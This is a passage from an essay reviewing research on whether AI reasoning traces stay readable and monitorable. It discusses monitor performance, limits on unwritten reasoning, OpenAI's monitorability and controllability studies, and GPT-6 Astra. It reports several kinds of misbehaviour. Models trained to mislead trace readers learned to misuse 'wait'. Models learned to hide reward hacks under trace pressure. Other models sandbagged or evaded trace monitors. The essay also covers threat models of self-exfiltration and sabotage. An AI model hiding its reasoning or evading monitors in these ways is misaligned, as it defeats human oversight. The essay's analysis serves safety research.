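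The accuracy figures probably also understate the ability of the models that write the most. The researchers allowed 8,192 tokens for the trace and answer together, and R1 averaged 5,552 on GPQA. It got 55% of the questions right, while DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for the original R1 on the benchmark's Diamond subset. Some of R1's attempts probably reached the token limit before finishing. If so, R1, which ranks near the top for transfer utility, is more capable than the table suggests, which is further evidence against the headline claim.

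### Why short traces score badly

Trace length predicts transfer utility much better than model accuracy does. The rank correlation between length and transfer utility is 0.83 on MATH, 0.83 on GPQA and 0.69 on LSAT. The five models with the shortest traces all have a transfer utility of 45% or less. They include the two Gemma models, which are among the least accurate, so traces from less capable models can also be of little help to weak ones.

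One explanation is that longer traces include more of the intermediate steps. Another is that they state the answer early and then check it, so the weaker model can copy it. To test this, the researchers removed every prefix that already contained the answer. Kimi K2 Thinking's transfer utility on MATH fell from 60% to 43%, moving it from first place to sixth, and on GPQA it dropped from second to ninth. Much of its advantage therefore came from answers already stated in the trace. However, without those prefixes, OpenReasoning came first on all three tasks and R1 stayed in the top three. The gpt-oss-120b model came last on both MATH and GPQA, so stating answers late doesn't explain its low score.

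The researchers also adjusted the scores for length, and argue that the rankings are robust to this because the adjusted and original rankings correlate at 0.73. That figure again pools the three tasks, and the correlations within MATH and GPQA are only 0.41 and 0.44, so much of the original order on those tasks reflects length. But the adjustment may overcorrect, since writing out a missing step can make a trace easier to follow as well as longer.

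Developers therefore face a trade-off, because length penalties make traces cheaper to generate but can also remove steps that a weak monitor needs. Ordinary reward models are unlikely to fix this, since the scores of the three that the researchers tested had almost no correlation with transfer utility among correct traces.

### Dense text and drifted text

Dense text, such as "The quotients are 2, 3 and 7, so 21", leaves out steps that the reader must supply. Drifted text, such as "lantern 147, lantern 21, so 21", uses words in ways the reader doesn't know. A small model might fail with either, and transfer utility would be low both times. A more capable reader can fill in the missing arithmetic, but skill at arithmetic won't help it work out what "lantern" means.

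Results with stronger readers point toward density, though not decisively. On 151 MATH problems, Phi-3-Mini scored between 0.49 with the least useful model's traces and 0.75 with the most useful. The range was 0.62 to 0.85 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.83 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B, which was allowed to reason. Even with the least useful traces, Llama and Qwen got most answers right. But they could also solve many more of the problems unaided, so a high score doesn't prove that they understood the traces. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-6 Astra, whose compressed traces were almost fully usable by strong readers but only partly usable by weaker ones.

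Another result shows that shared writing habits matter somewhat. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced Phi-3-Mini with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, scores on MATH rose by 33 points for traces from models built on Qwen and by 24 points for traces from other models. On GPQA the gains were 17 and 13 points. The researchers attribute the difference to a familiar style that is easier to continue, though a private vocabulary within the Qwen family would produce the same pattern.

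The R1-Distill results hint instead that weak readers are more likely to be held back by missing detail than by unfamiliar words. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill to imitate an earlier R1's traces, so the two models should use words in much the same way. Weak readers still scored about 14 points lower with R1-Distill's traces, which are about a third shorter than those of the updated R1.

Rewriting the traces would separate the explanations:

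| Change | If steps are missing | If words have drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the missing steps and keep the wording | Weak readers improve | Little changes |
| Replace odd words and add no steps | Little changes | Weak and strong readers improve |
| Give the trace to its own model and to an equally capable outsider | Both do about equally well | The trace's own model does better |

Luo and colleagues propose the first of these tests and predict that expansion would help weak readers a lot and strong ones very little. They acknowledge that their own comparison doesn't isolate compression as the cause. Roytburg and colleagues didn't run any of the three tests, although their set-up would suit the first two well.

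Until someone does, low transfer utility is weak evidence of drift. The study also leaves out closed models, including o3, where the evidence for semantic drift is strongest. I think the gpt-oss scores mostly reflect density. They do little to weaken the claim that people can still read most traces, but they do weaken the idea that readability is enough for a cheap monitor to follow a trace.

### Whether low transfer utility hurts monitoring

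Roytburg and colleagues tested this by asking small models whether a trace was fully correct. Some errors occurred naturally, on problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the others by inserting one subtle mistake into a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer.

On MATH, transfer utility correlated strongly with Phi-3-Mini's performance as a monitor, measured by a combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms. The correlation was 0.85 for planted errors and 0.81 for natural ones. Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi K2 Thinking's natural errors but only 35% of gpt-oss-120b's. For planted errors, the rates were much closer, at 88% and 77%.

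The link is less reliable elsewhere. For a larger monitor, OLMo-3-7B, the correlation on MATH was 0.84 for planted errors and 0.14 for natural ones. On GPQA, where all the monitors performed close to chance, Phi-3-Mini caught 25% of gpt-oss-120b's natural errors and none of Kimi K2 Thinking's. Checking a scientific claim takes knowledge that a small model may lack, and a longer trace doesn't necessarily supply it. None of these errors involved deception, so the results provide little evidence about whether a weak monitor would notice a model hiding its intent.

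### Studies with human readers

People seem to prefer different reasoning traces from the ones that help small models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed each participant one of four kinds of text: raw R1 traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces generated by an algorithm. Participants rated the algorithm's traces the most interpretable and the raw traces the least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports the same order, and its participants also found R1's traces the most mentally demanding. Yet an updated R1 ranked third of twelve with the small models. This is likely because repetition tires people but gives a small model more chances to pick up the next step.

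These are ratings, and a person can find a trace pleasant to read without being able to spot its mistakes. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who described how they diagnose errors in traces, complained about both problems. Long traces overloaded them, and one said that some steps "make abrupt jumps". They asked for shorter traces with the assumptions and turning points highlighted, which would remove the repetition but keep the steps that matter.

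The user study in *ReTrace* (2025) comes closer to a direct test because it measures how well people understand a model's reasoning and how long they take. Each participant used raw text and two interactive displays of the reasoning. This design can show whether a better display helps, but not whether stronger models write traces that are harder to follow. To test that, researchers would have to give people traces from weaker and stronger models on the same problems, plant errors in some of the traces, and measure how many errors readers catch and how long they take.

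## Whether hard problems force reasoning into written text

The gpt-oss models leave out steps that a weak reader needs, but Korbak and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how many steps a model can leave out and still get the right answer. On hard enough problems, a model has to use its trace as working memory, because it has nowhere else to keep a long series of intermediate results. Models also tend to think out loud when they don't need to. Training could remove that habit, but it wouldn't remove the need to write out reasoning on hard problems.

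### Why long calculations pass through tokens

A Transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed at earlier tokens, so information moves forward through the text and up through the stack. It returns to the bottom layer only when the model writes a token, which is then read as new input. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence before it has to write something.

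Suppose a ball starts under the third of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups thirty times. Tracking the ball is easy for a model that writes down its position after each swap, because each new token depends only on the last position and the next swap. If the first three swaps are 3 with 5, 5 with 1, and 2 with 4, the model writes "5, 1, 1".

A model that has to answer immediately must handle all thirty swaps inside its layers. A model with 24 layers would run out if it used one layer per swap, but it could instead combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. The ball's position partway through the sequence has not yet been computed, so each combination has to record where a ball would end up from any of the five cups. The first two swaps become "1→5, 2→2, 3→1, 4→4, 5→3". Thirty swaps shrink to 15 combinations, then 8, 4, 2 and 1.

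| Method | Steps in sequence for 30 swaps | For 1,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Write the position after each swap | 30, spread over 30 tokens | 1,000, spread over 1,000 tokens |
| Follow the swaps one by one, unwritten | 30 before the first token | 1,000 before the first token |
| Combine swaps in pairs, unwritten | 5 before the first token | 10 before the first token |

### What fixed depth rules out

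*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much written steps add to what a Transformer can solve. Without them, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, if each gate can read any number of inputs at once. Such circuits are good at counting and other work that splits into parallel pieces. Unless some widely held conjectures are false, they can't simulate every finite-state machine (the cup puzzle is one, with five states), determine whether a directed path connects two points in a network, or solve systems of linear equations.

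The number of written steps then determines what else becomes possible, where n is the length of the input:

| Written steps | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cup puzzle |
| About n² | Whether a directed path connects two points |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

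The last three rows assume a slightly generalized version of the usual architecture. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a Transformer with no limit on written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

These results describe what some Transformer could do with ideal parameters. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked what a trained model can do without its trace. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. With the trace replaced by text that doesn't depend on the trace's contents, such as filler, the model can't score above this ceiling, regardless of its training. On some tasks, the ceiling is no higher than the accuracy of guessing.

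One of those tasks, a harder variant of the cup puzzle, asks for the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects and has 60 possible answers. Small Transformers trained to write out each intermediate result were always right on series of up to 128 rearrangements. When filler replaced the trace, their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained on series of 32 rearrangements still depended on the trace after outcome-based reinforcement learning, scoring 71% to 80% with it and no better than chance without it.

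He and colleagues also conclude that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens. A length penalty like the one used on DeepSeek V3.2 can remove padding and repetition, but once only the steps that build on one another remain, further cuts must reduce accuracy.

### How far a few extra layers go

All these limits concern inputs that keep getting longer while the model stays the same size. Real problems have a fixed length, and for them a little extra depth makes a large difference. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a Transformer can follow any finite-state machine for n steps, by combining them in much the way described above, if it has this many layers:

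layers = 4 × log₂ n (rounded up) + 5

Thirty swaps need 25 layers and a thousand need 45. The layers needn't all be different, because a model can run some of them more than once, which is called recurrent depth. Adding width helps much less than adding depth. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on the rearrangement task, about five more layers doubled the length that a model could handle, while doubling the model's width added only about seven steps.

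Trained models can do better than the formula. He and colleagues gave small models the correct running result at every position during training, and models with two, four and eight layers learned to track about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, respectively, without writing anything. Thirty swaps are therefore a poor example of a problem that forces a model to write, although they seem like a lot to a person.

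Better examples are problems with no known way to combine the steps in parallel, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit or deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules, called Horn clauses, is free of contradictions. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even depth that grows with log n isn't enough to solve these problems, unless a conjecture that most computer scientists believe turns out to be false.

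Without a written reasoning trace, large language models fall far short of what their layers would allow. He and colleagues described the rearrangement task in words, as a series of rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a reasoning trace, none scored above 3%, even with only four rotations. With one, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the four-rotation problems. Four rotations take only two rounds of combining, so depth can hardly be the obstacle. The models did just as badly on a version in which the order of the rotations doesn't matter, which a fixed-depth circuit can solve.

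These models apparently fail because they haven't learned the task in this form, so the claim that hard problems require written reasoning is less secure than the theorems suggest. For many problems of practical length, current models need their traces because of how developers trained them, and different training could reduce that need without changing the architecture.

### Needed text and readable text

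Even where a model must write, the argument shows only that the tokens carry the computation. The model tracking the ball could write "soup" for the first cup and "lantern" for the fifth and still find the ball. He and colleagues say explicitly that their theorems don't require a readable trace. In work cited by Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Ramji and others used reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason in an abstract language that people can't interpret.

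Korbak and colleagues accept this and add a second premise, that traces are readable by default because of pretraining. Unlike the first premise, this one rests on empirical evidence rather than a theorem. Earlier cases, such as R1-Zero's fairly ordinary English and the paraphrase test on Claude Mythos Preview, give it some support, but o3's use of "watchers" and "redwood" counts against it.

Baherwani and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-235B hide useful reasoning inside a readable trace. They gave it two school mathematics problems at once and used reinforcement learning to reward it for shifting its work on the second problem into its reasoning about the first. When a monitor also penalized visible signs of the second problem there, the model padded the first trace with more reasoning about the first problem, which improved its score. It never learned to encode its reasoning about the second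 problem. This is mildly reassuring, though training puts little pressure on a model to find a difficult way to exploit the reward when an easy one works.

Another reward did change how the model used a common word. The reward was higher if the model's own answer was right and a second model, reading the trace, was likely to get the answer wrong. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", argue for a wrong answer, and then give the first answer anyway. Every sentence made sense, but "wait" no longer meant that the model was reconsidering. Ordinary outcome rewards don't encourage a model to mislead its readers, so this result shows only what is possible when training rewards doing so.

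There is also more direct evidence that models are easier to monitor when they need to write out their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues summarize an earlier paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), as showing that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

### What models can do without a trace

How much reasoning has to appear in the trace depends on no-trace capability. In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues published scores for 13 models that had to answer at once. One task was to work out nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, and another was to multiply two four-digit numbers. These are four pairs of successive models from the same developers:

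| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic after filler | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% |

The newer model did better in six of the eight comparisons without filler, but the gains are very uneven, and the jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is by far the largest. If that jump is real, GPT-5.5 no longer has to write anything down to do five to seven dependent operations. Baherwani and colleagues warn against using the table to rank models, because they ran the models through outside services whose settings they couldn't control. Those settings can matter a good deal. Qwen3.5 scored 99.3% on multiplication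 through an outside service, but 90.6% when they ran it themselves.

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, placed before the answer. It carried no information about the problem, yet it raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic score by 11 points and its multiplication score by 10. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is less reliable because the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves, which may have affected which attempts they counted. Filler also made Opus 4.5 somewhat better at following a simple hidden rule while it did the multiplication.

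These gains are compatible with the theorems. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel but no more layers, so it can help with a short calculation but can't replace a long chain of steps. Some of the benefit may not come from reasoning. In one experiment on Qwen3-235B, filler still improved multiplication when the filler tokens couldn't access the question, so the model can't have used those tokens to work on it. Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning gave this model a larger benefit from filler that held up in later tests.

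Greenblatt, in a post for Redwood Research, estimates how long a problem a model can solve without writing, which is hard to infer from percentages on two small tasks. He uses the time horizon, a measure METR introduced. It is the length of problem, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time, here on fairly easy mathematics with no trace. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the median AIME competitor would take on each problem, rather than timing people. If its estimates are all too high by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate from one model to the next is still right. Errors that vary with difficulty would distort the growth rate too.

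Developers who want to strengthen a model's unwritten reasoning may have to train for it deliberately. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests whether models can learn to plan several steps ahead without writing. It avoids reinforcement learning because that method usually lets a model put its reasoning into tokens. OpenAI has separate data on what happens to a model's ability to work without a written trace over a real training run.

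### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

A model may write a long trace without needing one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the answers DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b had reached internally with what their traces had revealed so far. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer from a partial trace. They also gave the same partial trace to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it which answer, if any, the model had reached.

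Their measure of performativity is how much faster the monitor's accuracy improves than the probe's as the trace gets longer. It is near 0 if both improve together, which suggests that the model is still working out its answer as it writes. It is high if the probe is accurate from the start and only the monitor improves.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
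|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's results fit the necessity argument well. On recall questions, R1 had often settled on an answer long before its trace showed this, but on the hard science questions it needed the text. The contrast is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, but its traces have fewer steps, so the measurement is noisier. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

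Capability matters as well as difficulty. On the recall questions, the probe could identify the full R1's answer early in the trace. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that imitates R1, the probe's accuracy rose sharply only in the second half. A stronger model may therefore write a trace it doesn't need for a question that a weaker model has to work out in text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the most common mismatch across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks was also that the model kept writing after the answer was settled.

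Results on hard mathematics look more like R1's results on science questions. He et al. cut Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME 2024 problems at the halfway point and made the model answer. It got 33% right, and 38% of the half-traces already contained the correct answer, so there was little sign that the model had reached answers it hadn't yet written.

### Where the argument holds

The argument holds best for problems with many dependent steps that a model hasn't learned to combine or skip. Hard competition mathematics still fits this description for the open models He and colleagues tested. Replacing the trace with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025, and with an empty trace it solved none of the problems. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, four models lost 52 to 60 points, and the largest still solved about a third of the problems with no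 trace. Making a model answer without its usual trace may itself lower accuracy, as it did in Biddulph's experiment, but this is unlikely to explain losses this large.

The argument that hard problems force reasoning into written text is weak for factual recall and for short arithmetic in the strongest models. It is also weak for many of the judgements that matter for monitoring. Claude Mythos Preview could suspect that it was being tested without writing this down, and deciding to cheat may take no more steps than forming that suspicion.

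Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying its own parameters to another computer or sabotaging research, probably require extended reasoning because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They call this an open question, and expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning, particularly as people trust AI systems with more important work. Even on a hard task, a model has to write down only the reasoning that doesn't fit into its layers. The trace could contain every step of a difficult programming task and leave out the reason for inserting a flaw.

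## OpenAI's measurements of traces across training

Even when a model has to write down its reasoning, further training could change how much a monitor learns from it. OpenAI is well placed to measure this because it has the full traces of its own models, including versions saved partway through training. Its December 2025 monitorability study and March 2026 controllability study were both fairly reassuring, but a life-cycle study in November 2026 concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces.

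### What the monitorability tests found

The suite that OpenAI introduced in December 2025 has 13 evaluations spread over 24 environments. Some involve ordinary mathematics, physics and health questions. Others look for flattery, social bias, or misbehaviour such as cheating and lying. In each, a second language model tries to predict something about the first model's behaviour, and OpenAI scores the prediction with a measure called g-mean²:

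g-mean² = share of true cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. One that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72.

Monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than those that saw only the model's actions and final answer. When OpenAI let a monitor reason for longer about the behaviour of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, the monitor's predictions also improved faster if it could see the trace.

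Longer reasoning makes models easier to monitor, so OpenAI tried to get more of it by asking models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while their original reasoning was still in context. This improved monitoring most when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw the model's reply but not the new trace, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

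OpenAI followed two of its own frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar early rise in their small models. OpenAI notes that it has only two data points and that much larger runs could still cause a decline.

A smaller result from Google is consistent with this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that put direct training pressure on the trace. The share of reward hacks (attempts to game the scoring) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the trace caused the increase and the rest of the training contributed little.

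Larger pretraining runs generally produced models that were harder to monitor at the same level of capability. OpenAI trained a family of models that differed by a factor of 100 in pretraining compute, with the larger ones both deeper and wider, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems. In general, a small model reasoning at length could nearly match a large one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation needed to use the small model a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The trend is consistent with extra layers letting a model do more between tokens.

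### A drop late in training that turned out to be noise

One of the frontier runs had originally seemed to show a decline late in reinforcement learning, on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the apparent decline to how OpenAI had selected problems for scoring.

In tests that add something to the model's surroundings, such as a hint, OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. The estimated effect is:

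effect = rate of the behaviour with the hint − rate without it

If the model gives the hinted answer in 50% of runs with the hint and 20% without it, the hint's effect is 30 percentage points. The hint then accounts for about three-fifths of the hinted answers in runs that include it, and a monitor can't be expected to find signs of the hint's influence in the rest.

OpenAI had kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero. But if a hint does nothing, about half of the estimates will be above zero by chance. The monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist. As the model sandbagged less during training, these problems made up more of the sample and the score fell. When the researchers read traces from late in training, they found that many of the wrong answers weren't the ones the hint had suggested.

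The new method uses 18 of the 30 samples in each group to decide whether a problem qualifies. The effect must exceed 1.96 times its standard error, which should happen for only about 2.5% of problems with no real effect. OpenAI then calculates the score from the other 12 samples, because reusing the first 18 would favour problems that qualified by luck.

With this filter, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualify from about step 600 onward, which is too few for OpenAI to report a score. The correction therefore removes the evidence of a decline without showing that monitorability held up. As a model misbehaves less often during training, researchers also have fewer cases for testing whether they could still catch misbehavior. The tests based on ordinary tasks avoid this problem, but OpenAI doesn't know how well they predict failures in real use.

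### How often models can control their traces

OpenAI's controllability study, conducted with researchers at three universities, addresses a different danger, that a model might disguise its reasoning from a monitor. The paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, introduces CoT-Control, a test of more than 13,000 tasks based on existing benchmarks. Each task combines a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding a certain word or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that comply.

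The study covered 13 models, which Shivam lists in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, o3, o4-mini, three Claude models, two Qwen3 models, two gpt-oss models and DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the models scored 37.8% to 69.3% at following instructions about their final output, much better than they did on instructions about their reasoning. When told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, GPT-5.2 used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times.

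OpenAI gives 0.1% as the lowest score and says that no current frontier model exceeded 15.4%, while The Decoder reports a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI did not count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then about a year old, as a current frontier model, though OpenAI's post doesn't confirm this. If so, the scores for all 13 models range from 0.1% to 36.1%, and Shivam was wrong to apply the narrower range to the whole list.

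Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score may be high partly because the researchers could see its full traces. Unless the researchers had special access, they would have scored the other two Claude models on summaries of their traces, which might not stay in lowercase or avoid a forbidden word even if the full traces did. Those two models could therefore have seemed less controllable than they were.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and harder tasks reduced it. Telling models that they were being monitored raised scores by up to four percentage points. The best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model with seven billion parameters trained on mathematics. Its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

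Longer traces could explain some of that fall, since a model has more chances to break a rule in a long trace. If a model obeys an instruction in 99% of its sentences, and a single lapse counts as failure, it passes about 82% of the time with a 20-sentence trace and about 5% of the time with a 300-sentence trace. OpenAI now reports scores at a stated length to reduce this problem. At 10,000 characters, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.2% and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3%.

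The researchers did not try to train models to control their traces, so the low scores don't show how well models could learn to do so. OpenAI also says it doesn't understand why the scores are so low.

### Why the life-cycle study is less reassuring

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. It uses high no-trace capability and high controllability as indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor. The models range from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

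No-trace capability improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the version that has only been pretrained. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave the actual next token)

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. By this formula, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A later model scoring 0.76 would give it about 47%.

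Better prediction would plausibly bring more unwritten reasoning, because human text often gives a result without the working, and a model can predict that result only by calculating it within its layers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between better prediction and unwritten reasoning. But base models with lower perplexity often have more layers too, so the correlation alone can't separate the effect of better prediction from that of extra depth.

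The findings on controllability differ from those of the March study but are compatible with them. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability in the OLMo run, while Wang and colleagues find that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase it, not that they always do.

The difference probably comes from what the training rewarded. OLMo's rewards depended on mathematics answers, so they didn't encourage it to follow instructions about style. Frontier models also train on long tasks with many instructions, and a model that learns to check those instructions when it acts could start checking them in its trace too. Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect if the example traces already comply with instructions. To test this, researchers would have to train one copy of a base model on mathematics alone and another on tasks with many instructions, then compare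 controllability at equal trace lengths.

The amount of reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how well a model can control its reasoning trace. OpenAI's controllability scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In October 2026, Cheng wrote that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its trace than any current model, so that ability didn't come from the newest training methods.

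The prediction that models will become harder to monitor is easier to reconcile with the December study. OpenAI had already found that larger base models were less monitorable at equal capability, and its finding that monitorability changed little under reinforcement learning came from only two runs. The prediction is weakest where it relies on controllability, since Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. In a passage Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

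### The missing measurement of readability

None of the three studies directly measures how readable traces are. Monitorability comes closest because, as Guan and colleagues explain, a monitor can fail when it can't interpret the trace. But it can also fail when the relevant information is missing, and the score combines both kinds of failure. Suppose that early in training a model mentions a hint in 60% of the traces the hint influenced, and the monitor can interpret every mention. Later, the model mentions the hint in 75% of such traces, but in wording that the monitor can interpret only 80% of the time. The monitor catches 60% of the cases both times, although the traces have become less legible.

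Guan and colleagues also point out that a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow a long multiplication that skips this step. A strong monitor could likewise guess what a strange word means from its context, so its score could stay high even as the traces became less legible.

Some of the scores are based on more than the trace. In the December comparison of small and large models, the monitor had access to all of each model's messages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from "a model’s reasoning and actions". By that definition, a model's reasoning could become less readable while the model remained just as monitorable, provided that monitors could still detect such problems from its actions.

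Controllability is even less related to readability. A model could write clear English but be unable to avoid the word "XOR" when asked, or it could write in the "lantern" code and still switch to lowercase on request. Greater control might help readability, because a developer could tell the model to write clearly, but a model that rewrites its reasoning to please a reader may also leave things out.

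In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a co-author of the controllability study treats drift away from legible English as a separate risk. He says that models already use some words idiosyncratically, with o3's vocabulary the best-known example, and that it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring. OpenAI could find out by giving the traces from its two frontier runs to a legibility judge, such as the one Emmons and colleagues used, and comparing the results with its existing monitorability scores.

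### How much weight OpenAI's own tests deserve

Outsiders can't repeat the most important of these measurements because they don't have the raw traces or the intermediate versions of OpenAI's models. They can still check the methods, because Guan and colleagues released most of the monitorability datasets and the scoring code, leaving out evaluations that use private or restricted data. CoT-Control is also public. Other developers could run both on their own models, and academics could run them on open-weight models.

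OpenAI has reasons to want reassuring results, since it relies on monitoring to argue that its models are safe. The life-cycle study deserves more weight because it weakens the case for a safeguard OpenAI depends on. It isn't entirely against OpenAI's interests, however. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and one of the study's senior authors, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross them until they have better ways to monitor AI. A link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning supports his proposal.

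OpenAI accidentally exposed reasoning traces to graders, which affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or non-reasoning models, but not GPT-5.5. Its internal investigation couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure than the ones it tested for. Redwood Research's reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That is a good result for a company investigating itself, but the reviewer was judging OpenAI's evidence and had not run the tests independently.

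A dispute over staff has made OpenAI's independence harder to judge. Around the start of October 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, an author of both the controllability and life-cycle studies. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had raised concerns that a new architecture might make models' reasoning less transparent. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A month later, it still published the life-cycle study, with Korbak's name on it and an unfavourable conclusion. This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't suppress such findings.

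The flat monitorability scores are moderate evidence that reinforcement learning did little harm in two runs. The evidence would be stronger if an outside group with access to the traces reached the same result. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It plans to use versions of models from different points in training to test whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

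## GPT-6 Astra: less reasoning written down

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026. Its earlier model o3 wrote long reasoning traces, partly in a vocabulary that people could not follow. Astra's traces are generally understandable, but they are shorter, and some are empty. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with OpenAI's earlier models. Press reports about Astra's architecture soon started a dispute over the cause.

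### Shorter traces and lower scores

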